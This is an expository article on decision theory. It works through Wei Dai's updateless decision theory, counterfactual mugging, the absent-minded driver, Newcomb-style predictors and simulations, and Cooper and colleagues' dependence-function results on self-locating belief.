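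The physical world can be treated as a program of this kind, which runs S wherever the agent makes a decision. The agent doesn't know which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. If it values what happens in each program independently, it can give each one a weight, which works like a prior probability, and assign a utility to each way the program might run. More generally, its utility function applies to a list of execution histories, one for each program.

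When S receives X, it estimates, for each possible output, how all the programs on the list would run if it gave that output for X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition", because no agent can work out every logical consequence of its own output. He leaves open how this subroutine works and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

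| Step | Agent that updates | Dai's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving X | removes the worlds in which it would not receive X and rescales the remaining weights | keeps every world at its original weight |
| Locating itself | forms a belief about which decision point it has reached | finds every place where a world program calls S with X |
| Considering an output | works out the results in the worlds that remain | works out the results in all worlds, including those where somebody only predicts its response to X |
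| Choosing | maximises expected utility given X | maximises expected utility under the original weights |

Dai's agent can still ignore a program that never calls S with X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way, because such a program adds the same amount to the value of every option. In the lamp bet, when the agent sees red, the worlds with a green light are programs of this kind, so updating makes no difference there.

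Dai uses an urn example to show that his agent can reproduce Bayesian predictions. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and somebody draws them one by one without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. After two red balls, a Bayesian says 3/8, because three of the eight remaining balls are red.

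Dai's agent considers every order in which the balls could come out. A share of 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 of these orders begin with two reds, and only these produce the input "red, red". If the agent answers r to that input, its answer contributes

2/9 × [3/8 · log r + 5/8 · log(1 − r)]

to its average score. This is highest at r = 3/8. A Bayesian would divide out the factor 2/9, but keeping it doesn't change the best answer. Dai adds that the agent could approximate the right predictions by brute force, generating many random functions from histories to predictions and looking for one with a high average score. That would amount to a search over policies.

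### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case in which Dai's agent chooses differently from an agent that updates comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

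Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, somebody who pays loses $100 for certain and gets nothing in return.

Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the offer after the toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand that penalises refusal. Omega will never return, so the agent can't gain by building a reputation. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin was deterministic, so that the agent can't tell itself that a copy in another branch of the universe gets the money.

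An agent that updates on seeing tails gives heads a probability of zero. Paying is evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but this prediction no longer affects how much money the agent has, so EDT and CDT both refuse to pay. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports the same verdicts and says that timeless decision theory's answer seems undefined.

Dai's agent continues to assign heads a probability of ½. His version of the problem swaps heads and tails and starts the agent with $100. When Omega asks for the money, the world program calls S. If the coin lands the other way, the program calls the function Omega uses to predict S's answer. An agent that pays ends up with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always keeps its $100. Paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

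Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Suppose that choosing to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by d. Paying then adds ½ × $10,000 × d to the policy's expected value and costs ½ × $100, so it is better than refusing whenever d is above 1 per cent.

In the discussion under Nesov's post, a defender of paying imagines the coin landing heads and Omega announcing that it would have handed over $10,000 if the agent were the sort to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were that sort. But an agent that refuses when asked on tails isn't that sort, whatever it wished beforehand. An opponent replies that heads and tails are no longer equally likely once the coin has landed, and that paying now cannot earn the agent the $10,000. Both are right about the probabilities and payoffs, but they disagree about whether the value of the policy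 gives the agent a reason to pay now.

A symmetric version seems to favour paying more strongly, because the agent doesn't pay for the sake of a possibility that didn't come about. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing.

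An agent doesn't have to be updateless to pay in the symmetric version. After seeing heads, an evidential agent can treat paying as evidence that it would also have paid on tails, and so expect the $10,000 in the actual world. A causal agent refuses because paying now does not affect the prediction. The example is therefore a clearer argument against CDT than against updating.

Another commenter invented "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise meets Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p. An updateless agent therefore pays only if its prior puts p below about 0.33. Even if it has already met Omega and has no reason to believe in No-mega, it can't use the meeting to change p.

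### The driver as a program

In September 2009, Dai applied his theory to the absent-minded driver. His world program calls S at the first crossing with a random string as input, and calls it again with another random string if the driver reaches the second crossing. Without these strings, S would receive the same input both times and could not randomise. The average payoff over all pairs of strings is highest if S returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. The driver therefore continues with probability 2/3, as he planned at the bar. If he can't randomise, S returns "continue", and he does not change his mind when he reaches a crossing.

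Dai asked why the driver shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each crossing, and then carry it out. Dai thought this compared well with the method of Aumann, Hart and Perry, which requires a belief about the driver's location, can allow inferior policies, and allows none if the driver can't randomise.

Dai offered several guesses about why they had not proposed this. The solution may have looked too simple to publish, or too alien for humans to follow. The authors may not have been thinking of an artificial agent that can change its own decision procedure. They were also trying to solve one puzzle about inconsistent choice, whereas Dai wanted a single procedure that would solve a whole collection of them.

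The theory handles both Omega's coin and the driver with the same calculation, which counts in its favour. But it addresses a narrower question about the driver than Aumann and his colleagues did. As a participant in the discussion conceded, the updateless driver never computes the probability that he is at the first crossing, so his success does not settle what he should believe there.

The calculation also goes beyond Dai's original proposal, in which S chooses an output only for the input it has received. To solve the driver's problem, S chooses the outputs for all the random strings together. Suppose there are a million equally likely strings and S reconsiders only one, taking its other outputs as settled. It can then change the driver's probability of exiting by only one millionth, so the driver who should never exit could remain stuck on always exiting. Dai had assumed that choosing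 outputs one at a time would lead to the best overall function, but in February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample.

### Two numbered copies

Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

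Under Dai's first version, copy 1 considers what would follow if S returned A for input 1, including what S would return for input 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If each choice instead implies that copy 2 makes the opposite choice, both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

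McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes both versions as formulas. Let E be a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and let U(E) be its utility. In UDT 1.0, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y for the input X. The agent returns the Y that maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible lists E. The input tells the agent which of its outputs it is choosing. It doesn't remove any world program from the list.

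In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a mapping f from inputs to outputs, which is a policy. M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f. The agent finds the mapping f* that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

and then returns f*(X). The numbered copies have four mappings to compare.

| Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 | Payment to each copy |
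|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings are tied for best, but the copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they pick the mapping in the third row, each copy looks up its own number in it, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

Some defenders of UDT 1.0 replied that it can also succeed, given a suitable mathematical intuition M. If M predicts that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, then copy 1 chooses A. If M also predicts that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 2 chooses B, and both predictions come true. Critics called this cheating, because whoever supplies M has already solved the coordination problem. The defence shows that the formula for UDT 1.0 permits the right answer, but an agent that has to find the answer itself needs more than the formula.

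UDT 1.0 can also fail when there is no tie. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. If it treats its two answers as independent and gives probability r to asking for $10 after the other result, then asking for $10 is worth 10r and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − r). It therefore asks for $10 whenever r is above 2/3. UDT 1.1 compares whole mappings from toss results to requests, so it always asks for $20. The agent that sets both switches to the left, although setting both to the right would be better, makes the same mistake as UDT 1.0.

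As McAllister points out, the search for f* does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate expected utilities again. But the search can be long. With two possible outputs for each of 20 inputs, there are more than a million mappings (2²⁰).

The repair works most simply if all the copies share the same program and preferences. If Omega labelled two different programs with a spade and a club instead of numbers, they might order the symbols differently and so break the tie differently. Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical links between decisions cannot always coordinate copies of one agent, it is unlikely to guarantee a fair outcome for several agents with different preferences.

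### What changes when the policy changes

An agent that gives up updating compares policies using its prior probabilities, but this doesn't determine what else it should expect to be different if it followed a different policy. That depends on M, which Dai leaves open. An evidential agent can use probabilities conditional on the policy, and a causal agent can use the effects of adopting the policy, so both EDT and CDT can have updateless versions.

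*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a problem in which EDT and CDT recommend different actions, even without any observation. A parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and also attracts its hosts to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which the agent would enjoy petting. Petting the kitten doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it.

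Suppose petting is worth 1 and infection costs 10. Half the population is infected, and 80 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of the others pet the kitten. An evidential agent values petting at 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and abstaining at −0.2 × 10 = −2, so it abstains. A causal agent keeps the probability of infection at one half, so it values petting at −4 and abstaining at −5, and it pets the kitten. Since neither has observed anything, giving up updating wouldn't change either decision.

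In counterfactual mugging, an updateless evidential agent pays because it treats its policy as evidence about Omega's prediction. An updateless causal agent's choice depends on when it evaluates policies. If it does so before Omega examines it, its policy can influence the prediction, so it prefers to pay. If it does so after the examination but before the toss, the prediction is already fixed, so it prefers to refuse. These verdicts assume that the agent rules out being a simulation Omega runs to make its prediction.

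| Agent | Pets the kitten | Pays Omega on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updating CDT | yes | no |
| Updating EDT | no | no |
| Updateless CDT, evaluated before the examination | yes | yes |
| Updateless CDT, evaluated after the examination | yes | no |
| Updateless EDT | no | yes |

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, recommends petting the kitten and, in its policy form, paying Omega. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, had already advised agents to choose as though they controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. A functional agent supposes that its decision function gives a different output, and that everything else computing the same function changes to match. Under this supposition, Omega's prediction changes even if Omega made it long ago, but the probability of infection stays the same because the parasite doesn't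 compute the function.

In the policy form, the agent chooses the mapping f that maximises

EU(f) = Σ P(o | do(D = f)) · u(o),

where o is an outcome, P is the prior and D is the agent's decision function. The expression "do(D = f)" means that the agent sets D to f in its model without treating this as evidence about whatever caused D to be as it is. The agent then performs the action that f prescribes for its observation. The formula has the same structure as UDT 1.1 but is more specific about how to compare policies. According to Soares, Dai doesn't endorse this use of causal graphs and hopes that conditional probabilities will do the job once there is a good theory of uncertainty about logic.

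Choosing a policy rather than a single action matters in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent whose policy is to take only the large box when it is full gets $1,000,000. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full will find it empty, and can get at most the $1,000 in the small box.

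An agent that updates on seeing the million can get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. CDT recommends this, and so does EDT, since the agent's choice can't be evidence about contents it has already seen. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with this advice because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Agents disposed to take one box do better in this problem, so they count taking one box as rational.

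### Treating the policy as evidence

An agent can evaluate whole policies and still update on what it sees. Everitt and colleagues study agents that alternate between acting and observing, and find that CDT has one natural extension to this setting and EDT has two. An action-evidential agent updates its beliefs on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent updates on its entire policy.

The difference can affect a decision even when both agents expect to behave alike later. Suppose that, before meeting the kitten, the agent can pay 6 for a bet that pays 10 if the agent is infected. A blood test then settles the bet and tells the agent the result. As before, half the population is infected. According to its model of itself, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of petting the kitten if it is infected and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, even once it knows the test result.

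Both agents expect to pet the kitten, because by then they will know the result and petting will give them no more evidence. Buying the bet is not evidence of infection either, so the action-evidential agent values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 and declines. The policy-evidential agent takes its plan to pet the kitten as evidence that it is infected, so it values the bet at 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 and buys it.

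The policy-evidential agent is not updateless, because it evaluates the rest of its policy given what has happened so far. When Omega tells it that the coin landed tails, it gives heads a probability of zero and refuses to pay. An updateless evidential agent would also treat its policy as evidence, but it would keep the probability of heads at ½.

Both kinds of evidential agent need to be uncertain about their own behaviour. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, because the agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible. If an updateless agent compares policies by conditional probability, it likewise can't evaluate a policy it is certain it won't follow.

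### Keeping a plan and reconstructing one

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because it adopted it. He contrasted this with sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will want to do later and considers only plans that it expects to follow. Suppose an agent hears about Omega's offer before the toss and cannot bind itself. A sophisticated agent that expects to update on tails predicts that it will refuse to pay, so it does not expect to get the $10,000. A resolute agent plans to pay, and does so if the coin lands tails.

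In Nesov's version, the agent hears about the offer only after the toss, so a resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep and can refuse. An updateless agent still pays, because it works out which policy would have been best under its prior and follows it. Similarly, an updateless driver can do this calculation for the first time at a crossing, without having planned his trip at the bar as a resolute driver must.

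A resolute agent has to remember its plan, but an updateless agent can forget the plan as long as it can reconstruct its prior, its options and the way it breaks ties. In Halpern and Pass's example with two equally good plans, an agent that always breaks ties the same way can recompute its plan and carry on.

A resolute agent may adopt its plan after learning something relevant. Suppose it glimpses the coin, becomes 99.5 per cent confident that the coin landed tails, and only then hears about Omega's offer. A plan to pay is then worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so the resolute agent plans to refuse and keeps to that plan. An updateless agent that remembers the same glimpse still gives heads a weight of ½, so it pays.

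## Predictors and imperfect copies

An agent that follows CDT and updates in the ordinary way may still pay Omega, and may take one box in Newcomb's problem, if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation. A predictor that runs copies of the agent has the same effect as memory loss, because it creates a second decision point that the agent can't tell apart from its own.

### Choosing inside a prediction

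Suppose Newcomb's predictor predicts by simulating the agent exactly. The simulated agent seems to see the same two boxes and remember the same past, so an agent about to choose can't tell whether it is simulated or real. In the decision tree, play passes through two nodes of a single information set, first for the simulated choice and then for the real one. This makes Newcomb's problem a memoryless environment, even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

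If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which is worth $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. At even odds, one-boxing is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues credit this argument to Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, among others. It doesn't need even odds, since one-boxing is the better choice whenever the agent's probability of being simulated is above 1 in 1,001. But it does require the simulated agent to care how much money the real one gets. A selfish simulation that expected to be switched off after choosing would have no reason to prefer either option.

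In counterfactual mugging, Omega needs to simulate the agent only if the coin lands heads, and it tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is therefore equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads, so it values paying at $4,950, as it would have before the toss.

Functional decision theory also favours one-boxing and paying, but it treats one decision as determining both the prediction and the physical act. In the simulation argument, the agent causes only one of them and doesn't know which.

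### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

Cooper and colleagues next consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. One-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 beforehand, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. They imagine that this predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box with probability ½ without looking at the agent. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box.

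This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A halver gives tails a probability of ½ and divides it equally between the two decisions, so she gives a probability of ¼ to being simulated. A thirder gives each of the three possible decisions a probability of ⅓.

Both causal agents take one box when the transparent box holds $1,000, but they can disagree when it holds more.

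| Transparent box | Gain from one-boxing, judged beforehand | Causal thirder's estimate | Causal halver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $499,000 | $332,667 | $249,250 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $66,667 | −$50,000 |

The thirder's estimate is always the planner's divided by 1.5, the expected number of decisions, so the thirder and the planner agree on which option is better.

A predictor with the same accuracy could instead simulate the agent every time and then do the opposite of what the simulation suggests in a quarter of cases. The chance of being simulated is then ½ under both belief rules, and one-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box by only ½. With $400,000 in the transparent box, both agents now value one-boxing at ½ × $500,000 − ½ × $400,000 = $50,000. This change in method makes the halver change her choice, even though it affects neither the predictor's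 accuracy nor any policy's value. The thirder's probability of being simulated also changes, but she makes the same choice as before.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

A puzzle named after the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh raises the same difficulty without copies or memory loss. Ten people want to raise money for a charity and can agree on a plan before they go to separate rooms. A fair coin then determines how many randomly chosen people become "deciders", one after heads and nine after tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not who else is. If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If every decider says "nay", it gets $700 either way. If the deciders disagree, it gets nothing.

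Planning to say "yea" is worth $550 and planning to say "nay" is worth $700. But someone who learns that she is a decider becomes 90 per cent confident of tails. If she assumes that all the deciders will answer as she does, "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

Her 90 per cent is ordinary updating, since she is nine times as likely to be a decider after tails. The mistake is to combine it with the assumption that her answer determines everyone else's. Nine people reason this way after tails and only one does after heads, so tails gets nine times the weight, although the charity receives a single payment. Conitzer's Dutch book with the white and black rooms exploits the same combination.

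A causal decider takes the other answers as given. If the others say "nay", she expects $700 from saying "nay" too and $10 from saying "yea". If they say "yea", she expects $910 from saying "yea" too and $70 from saying "nay". Both plans are therefore ratifiable, but "yea" is only locally best.

The problem turns into counterfactual mugging as the group grows. Compared with "yea", "nay" costs the charity $300 after tails and gains it $600 after heads, so a planner values it at ½ × $600 − ½ × $300 = $150. Suppose there are n people, with n − 1 deciders after tails and one after heads. A decider who takes her answer to settle everyone's then values "nay" at

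$600/n − $300(n − 1)/n.

This is −$210 for ten people and approaches −$300 as n increases. In the limit, she is certain of tails, and saying "nay" means giving up $300 for the sake of the $600 that the charity would have gained after heads. These are the payoffs of counterfactual mugging, but there is no longer a decider after heads, so we have to add a predictor of what one would have said.

Suppose the charity follows the answer of one decider drawn at random. A decider's answer always counts after heads, but counts with probability 1/(n − 1) after tails. Each person is therefore as likely to be a decider whose answer counts after heads as after tails, and "nay" gains $300/n on average. A causal agent says "nay" however large the group is. Once a predictor replaces the last decider after heads, a causal agent who is certain of tails expects only to lose $300 by saying "nay", so she changes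 her answer. If she thinks she might be the predictor's simulation, she still has a reason to say "nay", because she might be in the last decider's position. This gives some support to the simulation argument, since someone who rejects it has to explain why replacing a person with an accurate simulation should reverse the right choice.

### Whether the agent could be a prediction

A predictor might rely on a gene, a psychological test or a study of the agent's childhood instead of simulating anyone. None of these methods seems to involve a copy of the agent who could wonder whether they are real.

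Cooper and colleagues suggest a functional reply, that perhaps only a thing's behavior should determine whether an agent could be that thing. On this view, if the agent believes that something will act exactly as it does, it should treat that thing as an exact copy, whatever the mechanism.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a related equivalence, which he takes from David Lewis. A predictor could make its forecast by putting a replica of the agent in the same situation, and a psychological twin's choice can serve as a forecast. Barnett concludes that a decision theory should take both predictors and simulations into account or ignore both. But he doesn't suggest that the agent might be the replica. He holds that the prediction depends on what kind of agent she is, and evaluates her policy as a cause of the prediction. His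 argument supports treating predictors and copies alike, which is a weaker claim than that an agent should be unsure whether it is the original or a copy.

The functional reply also requires an agent to give weight to possibilities that what it sees seems to rule out. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who face a Prisoner's Dilemma in shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only decision points where she would see shoes of her own colour, CDT can't take account of the link between their choices. To reach the best policy, a twin in red shoes must assign some probability to being the one in blue.

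### Dependence functions

Most predictors and similar agents are not exact copies. Cooper and colleagues use the term dependant for anything whose behaviour the agent expects to vary with its own policy. They describe the link with a dependence function F, without specifying what produces it. If the agent follows policy π, the dependant follows F(π). When there are two actions and the agent takes the first with probability p, an exact copy has F(p) = p. The predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of one-boxing and F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the box.

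Each decision point belongs to one dependant, which draws an action from its policy whenever play reaches that point. The ex ante value of π is the expected payoff when every dependant follows the policy that F assigns to it. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent can form beliefs about its location under which CDT permits the policy with the highest ex ante value.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming memories and chooses on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She therefore gets 2 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and 3 more if Theodora cooperates than if Theodora defects.

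If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each waking, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p).

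Dorothea can now treat herself as one of seven decision makers, six in Theodora's simulations and one real. Every course of events contains all seven, so thirding and halving both give her a probability of 1/7 of being the real one. In that case, cooperating costs her 2. If she is in a simulation, her vote matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating by 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on her other waking, with probability F(p), and the gain is then 3. Dorothea's expected gain from cooperating is

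(6/7) · 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) · 2.

The gain is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. It is negative at p = 0 and p = 1, where the other simulations always agree, so her vote can't matter. Always defecting is therefore ratifiable, but always cooperating is not.

The ex ante value is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and its slope is seven times Dorothea's expected gain. The value peaks at about 2.19, when p ≈ 0.88. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and the worst policy, p ≈ 0.36, is worth 1.68. The simulation model permits all three policies, including the worst one and the mediocre one of always defecting, just as CDT with thirding permitted the best, the worst and a mediocre policy for the driver who should never exit.

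### When simulations can reproduce the dependence

Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependant can be modelled as running N simulations exactly when its dependence function is a polynomial of degree at most N that can be written without negative coefficients. With N simulations, each possible list of their actions has a probability that is a product of the agent's action probabilities. The dependant responds to each list with fixed probabilities, which supply the coefficients and can't be negative. Theodora's function passes the test once it is written in terms of both p and 1 − p:

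F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³.

A polynomial always passes if no action's probability ever reaches zero, though it may need more simulations than its degree suggests. The function 4p(1 − p) fails. A dependant with this function never cooperates when p = 0, so it must defect whenever all its simulations defect. But when p = ½, it must always cooperate, even though all N simulations defect with probability 1/2ᴺ.

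A predictor with the agent's source code could read the agent's probabilities directly. The simulated agent would then suppose that it chooses a policy and that the predictor applies F to that policy. Cooper and colleagues show that this can rule out the best policy. In their example, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. The predictor behaves as if it ran four simulations. If all four choose the same box, it puts $3 in the other one, and if all four decline, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random. Otherwise both boxes stay empty.

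The best policy buys a box only about 5 per cent of the time and favours one of them by nearly four to one. If an agent with this policy is real, it would want to buy the less favoured box, because the money is more likely to be there. If it is simulated and can set a whole policy, it would also want to choose the less favoured box every time, so that the money goes into the box the real agent prefers. Either way, it has a reason to abandon the policy. This problem disappears when each simulated agent controls only its own action.

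### Approximate and local models

In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects the probability that Theodora cooperates on both wakings to be the same, so Theodora must cooperate with probability F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1) on each waking. The ex ante value is now 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should plan to cooperate for certain. No fixed number of simulations reproduces this function F(p), because it is not a polynomial.

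Dorothea can still approximate it. Suppose Theodora runs N simulations and uses the share that cooperate in place of p in F. As N increases, Theodora's behaviour approaches F at every p. Cooper and colleagues prove that this works for every continuous dependence function, and that the best policies of the approximate problems converge to the best policies of the original one. For large N, Dorothea's expected gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1), which is small but positive, so she cooperates.

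The fact that ratifiable policies converge to a policy is, on its own, weak support for it. Cooper and colleagues point out that an approximation can stay close to F while having many small ripples, each of which may create new ratifiable policies. Almost any policy can be the limit of ratifiable policies for some sequence of such approximations. The best policies are more robust, because every sequence of approximations has ratifiable policies that converge to them.

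In a third method, the simulation model needs to be accurate only for small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow, because CDT considers only one change of action at a time. If Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain, one simulation per waking is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea assigns probability 1/3 to being real, where cooperating loses 1.6 on average because of the drug, and 2/3 to being simulated, where it gains 1.2. Her expected gain from cooperating is 0.27, so she has no reason to change her mind.

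Such a local model exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable. It depends on the policy Dorothea expects to follow, and may be wrong about other policies. If she planned always to defect, this model would give Theodora a 0.527 chance of cooperating on each waking, but the true chance is √0.1, or about 0.316. A causal agent never uses either figure, because she doesn't compare whole policies.

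### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues finally drop the simulations and assign self-locating beliefs directly. Suppose the agent changes π slightly, so that it takes action a with probability ε and otherwise follows π. For each dependant, they look for a weight ρ and a response τ(a), which is itself a probability distribution over actions, such that

F(π + ε(a − π)) = F(π) + ερ[τ(a) − F(π)],

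apart from terms much smaller than ε. The weight describes how strongly the dependant reacts, and τ(a) describes the behaviour it moves towards. An exact copy has ρ = 1 and τ(a) = a.

The agent's probability of being at a given decision point is proportional to the expected number of visits there times the weight of the dependant that acts there. If the agent takes action a at that point, it expects the dependant to draw its action from τ(a). This rule is called generalised generalised thirding, since it reduces to generalised thirding when all the dependants are exact copies and have weight 1.

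They prove that whenever F is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under this rule exactly when no small shift towards any action raises its ex ante value to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore ratifiable. The proof extends Piccione and Rubinstein's by using the weights to account for how much each dependant's behaviour responds.

The weights are not unique. In the twins' second problem, Dorothea can keep a weight of 1 for herself and use any large enough weight for Theodora. If she is certain that she will cooperate, her beliefs and expected gains are as follows.

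| Weight for Theodora | Probability of being Dorothea | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 1/201 | 0.004 |

A larger weight makes Dorothea more confident that she is Theodora but less confident that her action will affect Theodora's, and these changes cancel. Multiplying each gain by the total weight yields 0.8, the slope of the ex ante value. She therefore has no reason in this problem to prefer one of these probabilities to another. But they would lead her to make very different bets on who she is, so it is hard to regard them as her actual degrees of belief.

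The theorem also applies to any link that the dependence function contains. If the agent treats petting a kitten as evidence of a parasite, as EDT does, the parasite counts as a dependant. The agent would then assign some probability to "being" the infection and leave the kitten alone. Someone who accepts one-boxing but thinks this advice is absurd needs a reason from outside the mathematics to exclude the parasite.

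### Where modified beliefs fail

Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable belief rule works for every discontinuous dependence function. In their counterexample, a predictor poisons an agent's bottle of wine if it foresees any positive probability of the agent drinking it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, abstaining 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink.

Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If it is the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, so drinking gains it 1. It therefore wants to drink unless it is certain that it isn't the real agent, or thinks the wine might be poisoned even though its policy guarantees that the wine is safe. The theorem excludes both beliefs as unreasonable. It also requires that if the agent is an exact copy, it can affect what that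 copy does.

The difficulty depends on the predictor detecting any chance of drinking, however small. If the predictor instead ran 1,000 simulations of the agent and poisoned the wine whenever any of them drank, the chance of poison would vary continuously with the chance of drinking. The theorem for smooth dependence would then apply, and the best policy would be to drink with probability about 1 in 200,000.

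Cooper and colleagues also show that the dependants must be able to randomise independently. Their example uses the same two boxes, which cost $1 each, but the predictor runs only one simulation. It puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If the real agent and the simulation randomise separately, the best policy is to choose a box by tossing a coin, which earns 50 cents on average. If they share the same coin, the agent always picks the empty box, so it should decline. But under CDT, the agent should buy a box if it gives any probability to being the real agent, because whatever it thinks the simulation did, it believes that at least one box has at least a 50 per cent chance of holding $3. Changing its beliefs about where it is can't correct this, because the error comes from treating the simulation's choice as fixed.

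All of these methods require a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, so that the predictor's copy counts as a separate decision point. It is unclear how to extend them to an agent that simulates the predictor. If the predictor's simulation includes the agent's simulation of the predictor, neither calculation can finish simply by running the other. The agent might also work out the prediction before it chooses, and would then have to decide whether to let that result affect its choice. An updateless agent would need to set aside what it has calculated as well as what it has observed.

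## Whether the two levels answer the same question

In the poisoned wine example, a causal agent does not arrive at the best policy under any reasonable belief about its location. One response is that the action and the policy don't have to match, because policy theories identify the best rule to have and action theories identify the best act to perform. Neither kind of theory can then refute the other. Someone could hold that it is better to be a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, and also that taking both boxes is the better act.

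### Different things to evaluate

Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, distinguishes three kinds of theory by how much they simplify the agent's situation. In action theory, the agent is separate from the rest of the world, and the problem is to find the best action. In policy theory, the environment can respond to the agent's policy itself, as Newcomb's predictor does, and the problem is to find the best policy. In agent theory, the agent is a physical part of the world with limited computing power, and the problem is to decide which agent to build. Wyeth counts CDT as an action theory and functional decision theory (FDT) as a policy theory. EDT can be either, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole policy as evidence. He thinks it makes little sense to argue over whether CDT or EDT is better without specifying the simplification.

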